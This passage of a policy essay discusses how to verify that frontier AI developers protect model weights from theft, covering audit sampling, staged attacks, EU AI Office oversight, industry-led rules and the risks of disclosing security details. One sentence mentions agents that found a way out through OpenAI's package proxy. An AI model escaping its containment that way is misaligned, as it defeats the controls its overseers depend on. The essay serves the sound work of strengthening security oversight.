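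Whether an inspection finds a fault also depends on how many copies the auditor examines. Suppose 1,000 groups of servers each hold a copy of the example model, and five groups are badly protected. An auditor who checks 50 groups at random has about a 77% chance of missing all five. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to check about 450. Automated checks of every group would do better, but only for faults they were written to detect. The auditor's sample would also exclude any copy missing from the registry.

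This problem is worse for weights than for some of the assets that RAND's comparison industries protect. An inspector at a nuclear plant can detect missing fuel by counting what is there, but counting copies of the example model would not reveal a theft.

The law should be concerned with whether someone could steal the weights, and a staged attack comes closest to testing that. OpenAI's package proxy might have passed an inspection, but agents looking for a way out found one through it. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, however, because a method that works a quarter of the time would still fail in all of ten independent attempts about 6% of the time.

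Mitch and colleagues' strictest option combines these checks. Congress would make security standards compulsory for high-risk developers, and a government body would carry out audits, in-person inspections and its own staged attacks. The researchers rate this option highest for security and for the likelihood that companies would comply, but worst for the burden on industry. They are judging systems that don't exist yet, and their security rating is based on the assumption that the government could hire enough skilled people.

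The European code calls for red-teaming, but the company chooses the team and how hard the team tries. Companies also have to give the AI Office any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The Commission itself can request information and access models, as the AI Office's director explained in Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. But testing a model's answers doesn't reveal whether someone could steal its weights. The AI Office can't arrange test attacks on the systems around a model, so it has to rely largely on what companies and their reviewers report.

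Some developers want to write more of the rules themselves. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic argue that industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks in a fast-changing field. Developers know their systems better than any regulator, but Mitch and colleagues rate an industry-run certification scheme medium-low for security because it might have to set weak standards to persuade companies to join.

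### Does disclosure help attackers?

Developers reasonably object that publishing details of their security could help attackers. A thief who knew what size of transfer triggers a delay could stay just below it. The location of a decoy file or the name of a monitoring product could be just as useful. Anthropic gives this reason for withholding some details of its security roadmap.

The objection that publication helps thieves is much weaker when a company publishes only which controls exist and who has tested them. RAND has already published 262 controls for SL3, so a thief learns little from hearing that a company encrypts its weights and requires two people to approve a copy. A good control should also work against someone who knows about it, as AES does. If a company's defences would fail once outsiders knew their general outline, a former employee could already defeat them.

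Secrecy also leaves customers and governments unable to tell a careful company from a careless one. A developer could publish its Security Goal, the date of its last outside test, who ran the test and whether the testers reached the weights, while keeping thresholds, machine names and unfixed flaws secret. The code already separates the full report from the public summary, but it doesn't require the summary to include test results.

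If developers give the AI Office full details of their security, it may end up holding descriptions of every leading developer's defences, which would make it an excellent target for a foreign intelligence agency. The Act's confidentiality rules bind officials but don't keep intruders out. The office could instead send inspectors to read the most sensitive details on the developer's premises without taking a copy.
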